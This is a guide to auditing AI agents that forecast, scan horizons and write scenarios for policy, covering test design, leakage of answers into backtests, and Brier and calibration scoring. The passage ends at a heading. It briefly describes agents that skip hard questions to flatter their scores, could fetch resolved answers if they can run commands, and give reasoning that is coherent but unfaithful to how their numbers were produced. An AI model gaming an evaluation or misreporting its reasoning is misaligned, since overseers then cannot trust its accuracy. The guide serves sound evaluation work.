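# Testing and auditing AI agents that produce forecasts, horizon scans and scenarios for policy

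## What AI forecasting and scenario agents produce, and what can be checked

A forecasting agent uses a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) to search for evidence about a future event, reason about it and estimate a probability or a range. Policy staff usually want these estimates alongside horizon scans and scenarios, which are tools of strategic foresight, the field that explores several possible futures to inform present decisions. A horizon scan is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later, and it produces a list of these signals. A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* describes horizon scanning as gathering intelligence about the future and scenarios as accounts of what the future might be like.

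Language models can produce forecasts, horizon scans and scenarios, but the research on testing them covers only some of these outputs. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes only systems whose language model contributes to a prediction that can later be scored against the outcome. It excludes narrative commentary because nobody can score it. If a policy unit buys one tool for forecasts, scans and scenarios, only some of the tool's outputs will therefore have an established test.

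### Who uses these tools

In mid-2025, the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. About two-thirds already used AI in their work. Among those users, 69% applied it to trend analysis, 63% to developing scenarios and 60% to horizon scanning, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Most of this use was fairly simple. Of all respondents, 51% worked with off-the-shelf tools, and very few teams had built AI, including agents, into the whole foresight process.

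Users most often named saved time as a benefit (39%), while only 7% named better quality or scope. The most common concern was output quality and trustworthiness (30%), followed by transparency (12%). When the sources and logic behind an output are hidden, staff have to check so much that the exercise becomes an audit. Another 10% worried about bias from English-language, Western and historical data. Only 27% of users said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for this work. The organisers recruited through their own professional networks and that of the Dubai Future Foundation, so the figures describe engaged practitioners rather than foresight staff in general. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure how often the tools were wrong.

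Some governments have gone further than chatbots and built their own tools for horizon scanning. The British defence laboratory Dstl built an automated pipeline to find emerging science and technology. Before that, its analysts read up to 800 articles a month and found something useful in about 1% of them, according to Dstl's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has an in-house agent that searches social media and other sources for AI trends abroad, according to the Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. There is less public information about governments' use of AI for forecasting. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported in October 2026 that Mantic, which sells AI forecasts, had worked for the British government.

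### One question through an agent

In an invented example, a trade ministry's foresight unit is considering a forecasting agent, and the supplier has given it a record of 200 yes/no forecasts. All 200 have resolved, meaning that someone settled each question by its published criteria once the outcome was known. The unit wants to ask the agent, among other things, whether a large trading partner will raise its tariff on imported steel within a year, because the ministry would need months to prepare exporters. The steps below follow real systems, mainly the one that Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built at the investment firm Bridgewater and describe in *AIA Forecaster*.

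**Wording and splitting the question.** "Will they raise steel tariffs?" cannot be resolved until somebody specifies the products, the starting rate, the deadline and the publication that will settle the answer. A mistake in any of these produces a good answer to a slightly different question. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a commercial agent whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The agent put the probability at 7% after a five-minute run that used 212 sources and cost $8. A human superforecaster (someone with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) put it at 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. According to the agent's explanation, the United States has no routine population-wide count of colds, which means that the question may never resolve cleanly.

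Some systems then hand parts of the question to different models, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes. For the tariff, the parts might be whether an investigation finds harm to domestic producers, whether the government acts on the finding, and whether it acts in time. Suppose the models judge each part separately and give each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives 12.5%, which is correct only if the three are independent. If a single political decision drives all three, the true probability could be as high as 50%.

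**Search.** The agent sends a query, reads the results and uses them to choose its next query. The obvious error is to miss a fact, such as a notice in the partner's official gazette that no English-language outlet picked up. On one set of test questions, Alur and colleagues found an average error of 0.123 without search, 0.122 with the weakest search method they tried and 0.114 with their best adaptive search. An agent's ability to search the web is therefore poor evidence that it finds the facts that matter. In a test on past events, search can also give the agent information from after the forecast date. This leakage makes the agent look better at forecasting than it is.

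**Filtering.** Most of what a search returns is irrelevant, and the agent has to decide what to keep and how much to trust it. It may mistake ten articles that repeat one wire story for ten independent confirmations, or an old report on a tariff that the partner has since withdrawn for current news.

**Draft forecasts.** In the Bridgewater design, several agents research the same question independently, and each writes down a probability with its reasons. Many drafts start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. The base rate depends on which past events are counted as similar. If 3 of the partner's last 20 steel investigations led to higher tariffs, the base rate is 15%. If only the 4 investigations that fell in an election year are counted, and 2 of them led to higher tariffs, it is 50%. Alur and colleagues list anchoring on a wrong base rate among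 the reasons why single runs are unstable, along with missed information and randomness in the model, which occasionally produces an outlier.

**Aggregation.** Suppose five runs produce draft forecasts of 10%, 12%, 13%, 15% and 60%. Their mean is 22%. The fifth run may have relied on a false report, or it may be the only one that found the gazette notice. A simple average cannot distinguish these cases, yet it proved hard to beat. When the Bridgewater team asked a language model to weigh the drafts and pick a final number, accuracy fell well below that of the average because the model gave outliers too much weight. The team had more success with a supervisor model that identified where the drafts disagreed and ran new searches to settle those points, though these searches can introduce search and filtering errors again.

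**Statistical correction.** Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. An event with a true probability of 85%, for example, may get a forecast of 60%. Developers counter this with recalibration, a correction fitted on past forecasts and applied to new ones, in this case to move probabilities away from 50%. A correction fitted on one type of question can worsen forecasts on another, for example if the agent is already overconfident about tariffs.

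**The written brief.** The official who asked about steel will probably read a page of prose with a number in it. The prose may cite a source that does not support the claim, or one that does not exist, an error that has already appeared in published reports. It may also misdescribe how the number was produced. Xu and colleagues warn that an agent's reasoning trace can be coherent without being faithful, and that this is especially hard to spot in forecasting, where nobody yet knows the outcome. In a pipeline like this one, some mismatch is almost unavoidable. If the drafts contained reasons for 22% and the correction then moved the figure to 14%, the brief explains the 22% but not the change to 14%.

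### What can be checked in each output

A single probability is nearly impossible to fault. If the agent puts the tariff rise at 14% and it happens, the forecast may have been poor, or it may have been sound and the unlikely thing occurred. Agreement between forecasters does not settle it either. A second commercial agent gave 8.8% on the respiratory infection question, close to the first one's 7%, but two systems that read the same news can share the same mistake. The test has to come from many forecasts and their outcomes. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

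- Forecast 80%, the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Forecast 80%, the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The search results above are Brier scores. A set of resolved forecasts also allows a check of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which the agent gave 70%, about 70% should occur. (Calibration is one component of the Brier score, which statisticians can split into parts.)

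Omissions from a horizon scan are harder to check than the items it lists. Dstl's old figure of 1% of 800 articles, or about eight useful finds a month, shows how much reading was wasted. It doesn't cover developments reported in articles nobody opened, which matter more to a defence laboratory than wasted reading. A reviewer can strike false or trivial signals from an agent's list, but needs another list, compiled without the agent, to find the missing ones.

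Scenarios cannot be checked against an outcome. For example, the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines a handful of critical uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and who has access to it, into five narratives for testing policies. It deliberately leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government, and it states that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will contain elements of each and could move from one to another. No course of events by 2030 could therefore show that one of the five was "right". A reviewer can examine a scenario's reasoning (whether the steps follow and the assumptions hold up) and its usefulness, for instance whether a policy team that worked through it found a weakness in its plan.

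Some products on the market mix these types of output. The Straits Times reports that Mantic supplies an American company with likely scenarios of regulation in its sector. The most advanced systems now write their own questions about the future and attach probabilities to the answers. A scenario with a probability can be checked against events, so it should be tested like any other forecast, provided that somebody has written down what would make it true.

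### Why a good average score is not enough

Assurance is evidence, gathered by testing and review, that a system is good enough for a stated use. The stated use matters most here. The ministry's supplier will quote an average Brier score over the 200 resolved forecasts, but there are several ways an agent can have an excellent average and still be unfit for the steel question.

The scores above may look good because the questions were easy. If 5% of the events in a test happen, a program that answers "5%" every time, without reading anything, gets a Brier score of 0.0475. That is far better than any figure quoted above, yet the program cannot tell one event from another. Real agents' scores also depend on the questions. The Bridgewater agent scored 0.108 on a widely used public benchmark and a worse 0.126 on a set drawn from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events.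 Alur and colleagues had restricted the second set to politics, economics and technology, leaving out sport and weather, so its questions are more like those a ministry would ask.

An average can also hide poor results on the cases the ministry cares about. An agent that scores 0.10 on 190 routine questions and a poor 0.40 on ten sudden policy changes still averages 0.115.

The Brier score does not measure the consequences of a late warning. Suppose the ministry would start preparing exporters once the chance of a tariff rise passes 20%, the true chance is 25%, and the agent forecasts 15%. This error adds 0.01, the square of the gap, to the expected Brier score for that question, which would be negligible in an average over 200 questions. But because of the error, the ministry does not prepare exporters when it should.

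Policy questions also often have a different form from test questions. Officials want to know what will happen *if* they retaliate, and whether retaliation would be the cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judges that AI forecasters now match top humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI and human forecasters, tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Newer systems have probably improved, though how much is not yet known, and experts consulted for the post still placed them below superforecasters on these questions. Suppose the 200 forecasts in the supplier's record are mostly about who wins elections and where share prices will be in three months. They are then weak evidence of how well the agent would forecast a steel tariff a year ahead, and weaker evidence of how well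 it would forecast the effects of retaliation. They are no evidence of the quality of its scans and scenarios.

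## Choosing test questions and keeping the answers out of reach

If the supplier's 200 forecasts are mostly about elections and share prices, the ministry needs its own test. That test can fail if its questions are unlike the ones officials will ask, or if the agent finds the answers instead of forecasting them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found both faults in published evaluations in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), and advised caution about claims that language models forecast as well as people. They did not prove that the faults had inflated any particular result.

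### Building the question set

The ministry should begin with the decisions that the forecasts will inform. It cares about trade measures up to a year ahead, so the questions should cover tariffs, quotas and anti-dumping cases, with deadlines spread over one to twelve months. To avoid biasing the selection, it could list every trade investigation open in, say, ten partner countries on a given day and sample from the list at random.

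Ready-made question sets rarely suit policy testing. Paleka and colleagues counted 3,220 questions from a single database of armed conflict among the 6,402 in the public benchmark ForecastBench. Questions on the prediction market Polymarket are skewed towards sport and cryptocurrency prices, and Manifold, another prediction market, hosts personal questions such as whether the author will go to the gym today.

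Each question then needs criteria that two strangers would apply in the same way. The steel question might become: "On 1 October 2027, will the partner's published import duty on hot-rolled flat steel (customs heading 7208) from our country be higher than on 1 October 2026, according to its official gazette?" Two people who did not write the question should first try it on invented borderline outcomes, such as a rise that the partner announces and then suspends, or a quota above which a higher duty applies. If they disagree, the wording needs more work.

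Test questions are resolved wrongly often enough to matter. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reused 61 resolved questions from the live benchmark FutureX and corrected three, two of them because the recorded answer was wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when a search-based language model resolves the questions. These errors worsen the scores of confident forecasts most. A 95% forecast for an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.0025, but 0.9025 if the event is recorded as not having happened. Ten mistakes of this kind in 200 questions would add 0.045 to the average score, more than the gap between many competing agents.

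The forecast date is the moment after which no new information may reach the agent. It has to be the same for every agent in the comparison, because an extra week of news is an advantage. It should also follow a rule that can be applied without knowing the outcome, such as the first Monday of each month. "Thirty days before the tariff rose" is a bad rule, because only someone who knows that the tariff rose can apply it.

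The tester logs every forecast with its time, the model version, the instructions, the pages the agent read and any failed runs. The log also shows which forecasts are missing. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents and found that one registered a forecast on only 36.7% of the questions, while the others answered all of them. An agent that skips hard questions can get a misleadingly good average score unless the tester has set a penalty for missing forecasts.

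That decision belongs in an analysis plan written before the first question resolves. The plan sets out the main score, how to treat missing forecasts and cancelled questions, which subgroups to report separately (for the ministry, sudden policy changes) and what result would lead the ministry to reject the agent. Someone who can choose from enough scores and subgroups afterwards will find one on which the agent looks good.

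### How a convenient set misleads

Questions that close soon give quick results, but they can test a different skill from long-range forecasting. A duty in force today will nearly always be in force next week, so an agent can do well on week-ahead questions by reading the current tariff schedule. The steel question requires judging how politics will develop over a year. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, acknowledges this gap in the company's own products. FutureSearch's test questions run for months and its company forecasts for five years or more, and accuracy on the first does not translate directly to the second.

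Longer questions can also be nearly settled by the time the agent sees them. Suppose an agent scored 0.01 on 150 questions whose answers were obvious on the forecast date and 0.24 on 50 open ones. Its average would be 0.0675, which looks excellent, even though it did hardly better on the open questions than if it had answered 50% every time. A tester can guard against this by recording a simple forecast or a market price on the forecast date and reporting separate results for questions that it put below 5% or above 95%.

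A third kind of convenient set contains many questions about one event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions posed in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on who would win the presidential election. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 100 questions all depend on the winner and that each party has an even chance. An honest agent answers 50% throughout and scores 0.25. An agent that assumes one party will win scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1. If two such agents enter, one backing each party, one of them is certain to top the table. People do this too. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

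The tester should therefore cap the number of questions per event and treat the remaining questions about each event as closer to one observation than to many. Repeating the test from several forecast dates also helps. Changing only the deadlines is not enough, because every question asked in September 2024 would still depend on the same election.

### Live tests and backtests

A live test uses questions whose outcomes nobody knows when the agent makes its forecast. Paleka and colleagues call this the ideal, because no answer exists yet that could leak. A backtest uses past events and limits the agent to what was known before a set date.

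The main drawback of live testing is the wait. Running the agent costs little, but a year-ahead question takes a year to resolve, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. A tester cannot rerun a live test on the same questions after changing the agent's instructions. Results from short rounds are also noisy. The system built by Chai and colleagues came fourth, second, first and sixth in consecutive weekly rounds of FutureX.

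A backtest gives results within hours or days, and a tester can repeat it with every new version of the agent. The expense is in preparing the material that the agent may search, and the weakness is leakage. Buyers can easily miss that a clean backtest also needs a forecast date after the model's training data end and an outcome that is already known. FutureSearch puts the typical age of training data at 6 to 12 months, which leaves room for questions a few months long. A twelve-month question needs a model whose training data end more than a year ago, and the ministry would be buying a newer model. A clean backtest of a current agent is therefore usually impossible for the steel question.

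Backtests are good for discarding weak agents and comparing versions, but approving an agent for year-ahead questions requires live evidence. The ministry should therefore start logging live forecasts on the first day, before it has chosen a supplier.

### How answers reach the agent

A model can learn an outcome from its training data without having seen the test question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) traces this leak to text written after the forecast date and shaped by later events. For example, an article about lay-offs at a steel exporter may reveal that a tariff went up.

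Developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end, to warn users that answers may be out of date, but they do not guarantee that the data contain nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November. This may have been a guess, because the press had discussed a November visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, but the operator's standing instructions to the model can still contain later news.

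Some testers tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and about 477 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They told each model to use only what was known before January 2023, then compared its scores on questions that had resolved before any of the models' cutoffs with its scores on questions that resolved after all of them. Human forecasters found the two sets similarly hard (Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243), so a model's scores on them would have been about equal if the instruction had worked. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two scores. It did worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed only 33%, compared with 91% in business.

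Reading the model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of the explanations from models trained to reason did not mention later events. Yet these models still had a larger gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067.

**Date filters and edited pages.** Testers commonly restrict an agent's search to pages dated before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this works. The researchers ran searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the date filter set to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then graded each page for information from after that date. Leakage was "major" if the page allowed a strong inference about the answer or settled part of it.

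| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major leakage | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model gave the same grade as people on 76.1% of the 134 pages that both graded, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. An agent that opens ten pages per question would encounter a leak less often than these figures suggest, though one page is enough to give away an answer.

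The pages leaked later information in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 passed a filter set to 2021, although its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. An old article leaked only through a "related stories" box, which contained a headline from 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023, so a second check on stated dates would have missed it too. The subtlest leak was a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024. Leaks were more common for older forecast dates because the pages had had longer to change. About 46% of Google's pages contained later information when the forecast date was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

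El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on scores by giving a model different groups of pages for 93 questions from 2025. The model's Brier score was 0.24 with leak-free pages, the same as with no pages, and 0.108 (0.10 in the abstract) with pages that contained major leakage or the answer. All of the apparent benefit of search in this experiment therefore came from leaks. But the team had chosen questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the drop shows the effect of leaks where they occur and would probably be smaller across a full test. The same model also graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread a page the same way both times.

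Even when every page is correctly dated, the order of search results can reveal later events, because a present-day search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the filter set to before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

Suppose the ministry builds a backtest in October 2026 from questions that have already resolved, including some that ask whether a country will raise a tariff "by the end of 2027". Such a question can resolve before its deadline only if the tariff rises, so the answer to every one in the set is yes. An agent that knows it is in a backtest can work this out without knowing anything about trade. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way. They propose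 including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

Writing questions from news reports after the events creates a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. It also produces questions nobody would have asked beforehand, such as whether police would find a body in a bin on a particular block in Detroit. On one dataset made this way, simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes/no questions correctly by relying on such patterns.

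### What a leak does to the score

Suppose a quarter of the questions in a backtest leak. The agent scores 0.02 on these and 0.20 on the rest:

0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.005 + 0.150 = 0.155

If the leaked questions were otherwise as hard as the others, the agent's true score is 0.20. A competitor that scored 0.17 without any leaked answers would rank below the agent in this test, even though it would forecast better in use.

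This can happen even if the agent hasn't found the exact answers. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from p, the forecast without the leak, to the outcome y (1 or 0). The remaining error is (1 − w)(p − y), so the Brier score is (1 − w)² times what it would have been without the leak. For an event that happened, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. A faint leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 65%, cuts that score by three-quarters, to about 0.12. In the example above, moving the forecasts 68% of the way to the truth would be enough to cut the score from 0.20 to 0.02.

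By the same formula, a leak improves the agent's score only slightly on a question it would have got right anyway, but a great deal on one with a surprising outcome. Sudden policy changes are surprises that also receive heavy press coverage, so a contaminated backtest overstates the agent's accuracy most on these questions, which matter most to the ministry.

### How well the remedies work

**Frozen archives and crawl dates.** The most dependable way to stop an agent from finding the answers online is to let it search only stored copies of web pages. When FutureSearch poses a question, its research agents search the web and it saves what they find, typically 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses per question. Its first set of about 150 questions needed roughly 1.5 million. The agent under test later searches this store. The store has to exist before the outcome, so a ministry cannot create one now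 for last year's questions, and it holds only what the earlier agents selected.

A general news archive avoids some of that work. Goel and colleagues used 7.36 million articles from Common Crawl News, a public collection of dated snapshots that stay the same when publishers later edit their pages. The important date is the crawl date, when the archive copied the page, because a publisher's stated date may be wrong or may describe only the first version. A copy made on 3 March cannot contain news from April. The drawback is that an article published on 2 March but copied on 5 March is unavailable for a forecast dated 4 March. The team also blocked the agents' web access and let them open only their own workspace and the articles up to the simulated day. Otherwise, an agent that can run commands could fetch the answer.

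A supplier may report that its own check of stored pages found no leaks. *LEAP* (2026), for instance, reports checking every page and finding none with a timestamp after the forecast date or wording that gave away the answer. The ministry should ask where the timestamps came from. If they are the publishers' stated dates, the check could pass the page that mentioned Finland's entry into NATO.

**Leakage filters.** A leakage filter lets the agent search the live web but removes suspicious results before the agent sees them. Chai and colleagues built one that uses language models to read every search result and page, and blocks anything with a date after the cutoff or content that reveals the answer. Switching it on lowered the scores of five agents by 25 to 37 points out of 100.

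The team also sampled search results and pages that the filters had blocked or let through, and labelled them without knowing which had been blocked. The filter for full pages caught all 41 leaks, but a quarter of the pages it blocked were harmless. The filter for search results missed 2 of 26 leaks. Agents search often, so even a low miss rate can expose them to leaks. If each leaked result has a 2 in 26 chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others, and an agent's searches on one question return ten of them, at least one will get through 55% of the time.

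A more awkward problem is that the filter has to be given the true answer to recognise a leak. It blocked an article from before the Oscar nominations that correctly predicted one of them, and would presumably have let through an article that predicted the opposite. The evidence left after such filtering is biased against the true outcome. Paleka and colleagues note that filtering can also err the other way. A page that pointed to the wrong outcome before it was updated would have misled a forecaster at the time, but the filter now hides it from the agent.

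Chai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between filtered backtest scores and live scores, based on 11 runs of five systems. That is enough evidence to justify using a filter during development, but not to approve an agent. Adding other safeguards to the filter helps. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), for example, combines a date filter and a language-model check with date limits on the agent's other tools, and blocks the websites used to settle the questions.

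**Replayed markets.** *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays resolved Polymarket questions against a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The database returns nothing created after the forecast date, so the tester does not have to trust the agent to ignore later posts. The market's price on that date serves as a human forecast for comparison. As new markets resolve, a tester can add questions about events after the latest model's training, provided that the archive grows too.

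With search restricted in this way, access to the archive still improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. It made forecasts worse on questions about which song would top the charts, because the agents treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence. The size of the benefit may not carry over to other questions, because the team kept only the markets for which a program that knew the outcomes had searched the archive and rated the evidence strong. The models were also fairly small, and the typical forecast was for 23 days ahead. The design is worth copying for a trade ministry, which could use official gazettes and trade news in place of Reddit.

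**Probes for outcomes in the training data.** None of these measures removes an outcome from the model's training data. The simplest probe is to switch off search and ask the model, in several wordings, about events between the forecast date and today. A correct and specific answer reveals a leak, but a denial is only weak evidence that there is none, as GPT-4o's first reply about Biden and Xi showed. *TEMPO* (2026) uses another probe, in which the model dates each piece of evidence it uses and a second model checks the dates. This probe counts undated claims as clean, so it can miss leaks.

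A more common check compares scores before and after the training cutoff and treats better results before it as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is misleading. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could be in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model has better background knowledge of the months just after its training than of later ones, which produces the same drop in scores as a leak would.

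Their solution is to use a second model as a control, one whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved. Suppose the agent scores 0.12 on questions that resolved before its cutoff and 0.20 on those that resolved after it, a difference of 0.08, while the control scores 0.18 and 0.21 on the same two groups. The control's training data cannot contain the answers, so its difference of 0.03 reflects fading background knowledge. The remaining 0.05 is the estimated leak, and the agent's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.17. This works only if the control's knowledge fades at the same rate as the agent's. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent background knowledge, the method will overestimate the leak.

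Where no suitable control exists, a tester can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since background knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie tested leading models this way and found one such jump. In five models that had scored better on the earlier questions, they found no significant leak at the cutoffs they tested. These results need not conflict with the large gaps that Li and colleagues measured, because the two studies looked at different periods. Training data often contains little news from the last weeks before a cutoff, while an event from a year earlier has been written about many times. A backtest on older events can therefore be affected by leaks even when a test at the cutoff finds none, and the ministry should use only backtest questions posed after the model's release.

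## Measuring accuracy and calibration

Suppose the ministry has run a clean test of its own with 200 trade questions, and all of them have resolved. To keep the arithmetic short, the agent gave only four different probabilities. (Real agents give many more, and the tester sorts them into groups such as 0–10% and 10–20%.)

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened | 95% interval for the share |
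|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 12 | 15% | 9% to 24% |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| 90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 52% to 83% |

The agent's Brier score is 0.194, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to every question. But the score doesn't show what is wrong with the agent. It might be poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones, or it might do that well but assign the wrong probabilities, which is much easier to fix.

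### Splitting the Brier score

Statisticians separate the two faults by splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not, and it has a minus sign because more of it lowers the score. Let group k contain n_k forecasts with stated probability f_k, of which a share o_k happened. Let N be the number of forecasts and ō the share of all events that happened. Then:

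Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

In the ministry's test 68 of the 200 events happened, so ō is 0.34.

- Calibration error: (80 × 0.05² + 50 × 0² + 40 × 0.10² + 30 × 0.20²) / 200 = 0.009
- Discrimination: (80 × 0.19² + 50 × 0.04² + 40 × 0.16² + 30 × 0.36²) / 200 = 0.0394
- Base-rate uncertainty: 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244

The three terms give 0.009 − 0.0394 + 0.2244 = 0.194. The sum is exact because all forecasts within a group are the same. When forecasts are grouped into ranges such as 10–20%, the sum is only approximate.

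Two-thirds of the calibration error comes from the 30 forecasts of 90%, but calibration is a smaller problem for this agent than discrimination. Replacing each stated probability with the share of events at that probability that happened would lower the score only to 0.185. The agent's discrimination is 0.0394, compared with 0.2244 for a perfect forecaster.

The last part depends only on the questions. It peaks at 0.25 when half the events happen and is close to zero when events are rare. Brier scores from different question sets are therefore hard to compare. Many researchers instead report a Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the agent's score divided by that of a reference forecast. The ministry's agent has a skill score of 1 − 0.194/0.2244, or about 0.14, against a forecaster who always states the base rate. A score of zero would mean the agent did no better than the reference, and a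 negative score would mean it did worse.

That reference forecaster also shows why nobody should choose an agent on calibration alone. A forecaster who answered 34% to all 200 questions would be perfectly calibrated, because 34% of the events happened, but would have zero discrimination. The ministry would get the same number for a tariff rise announced yesterday as for one that nobody has proposed.

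### Drawing and reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot has the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of forecasts. The tester adds a diagonal line where the two are equal, and marks each point with a vertical bar for its 95% interval and the number of forecasts in the group.

The ministry's points start above the diagonal (events given a 10% chance happened 15% of the time) and end below it (events given a 90% chance happened 70% of the time), so a line through them is flatter than the diagonal. This means the agent is overconfident, with probabilities too close to 0% and 100%. A line steeper than the diagonal means its probabilities are too close to 50%. If every point lies below the diagonal, the agent's probabilities are too high at every level, perhaps because it treats announcements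 as decisions.

The intervals show which gaps deserve attention. The event happened in 21 of the 30 forecasts made at 90%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%. That range excludes 90%, so the gap is unlikely to be bad luck. The gaps at 10% and 60% could easily be luck. All of these intervals assume that the questions are independent, so they are too narrow if several questions depend on one event.

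Researchers often condense the plot into one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average distance between stated probability and observed share, weighted by the size of each group:

Expected calibration error = Σ (n_k/N) |f_k − o_k|

For the ministry it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.07, or seven percentage points.

The result depends heavily on how the tester groups the forecasts. Suppose the ministry had used two groups, below and above 75%. The lower group would have 170 forecasts averaging 27.6%, and 47 of those events happened, which is also 27.6%. Errors in opposite directions would cancel, and the expected calibration error would drop to 0.03. If each forecast were its own group, the error would be 0.344, because a single event either happens or doesn't. A supplier who quotes an expected calibration error should also give the groups and the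 number of forecasts in each.

The ministry's expected calibration error of 0.07 should also be compared with the error that luck alone would produce. If the true chances had been exactly 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, a test of this size would still have given an error of about 0.04 on average. The ministry's result is worse than that, but by less than a comparison with zero suggests.

### When to use the log score

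Any score used to select forecasters needs to be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is proper because, if the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, its expected value is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. The average distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, so ranking agents by it would favour those that exaggerate. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected distance of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30.

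The log score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is better. It differs from the Brier score mainly near 0% and 100%:

| Stated chance of an event that then happens | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |

If an event happens, a forecast that gave it a 1 in 100 chance gets almost the same Brier score as one that gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance, but the second forecast's log score is twice as bad. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between confident forecasts that turn out to be correct. Alur and colleagues point out that moving a forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% when the event happens improves the Brier score by only 0.000024.

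The log score is therefore the better choice when small probabilities matter, as in a warning system for rare and damaging events. But one bad forecast can dominate the whole test. A 0% forecast gets an infinite log score if the event happens, or if someone wrongly records that it did. For the ministry's ordinary tariff questions, the Brier score is the safer main measure, with the log score reported beside it. Any question with an extreme log score needs a second check of its resolution.

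Both scores are sometimes reported on other scales. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, always answering 50% gives 50, and the ministry's Brier score of 0.194 becomes 56. The paper also uses a log score from Metaculus, 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A certain and correct forecast earns 100 points and a 50% forecast earns none. Giving 1% to something that happens loses 564 points, which takes six perfect forecasts to offset.

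### Scoring numeric forecasts

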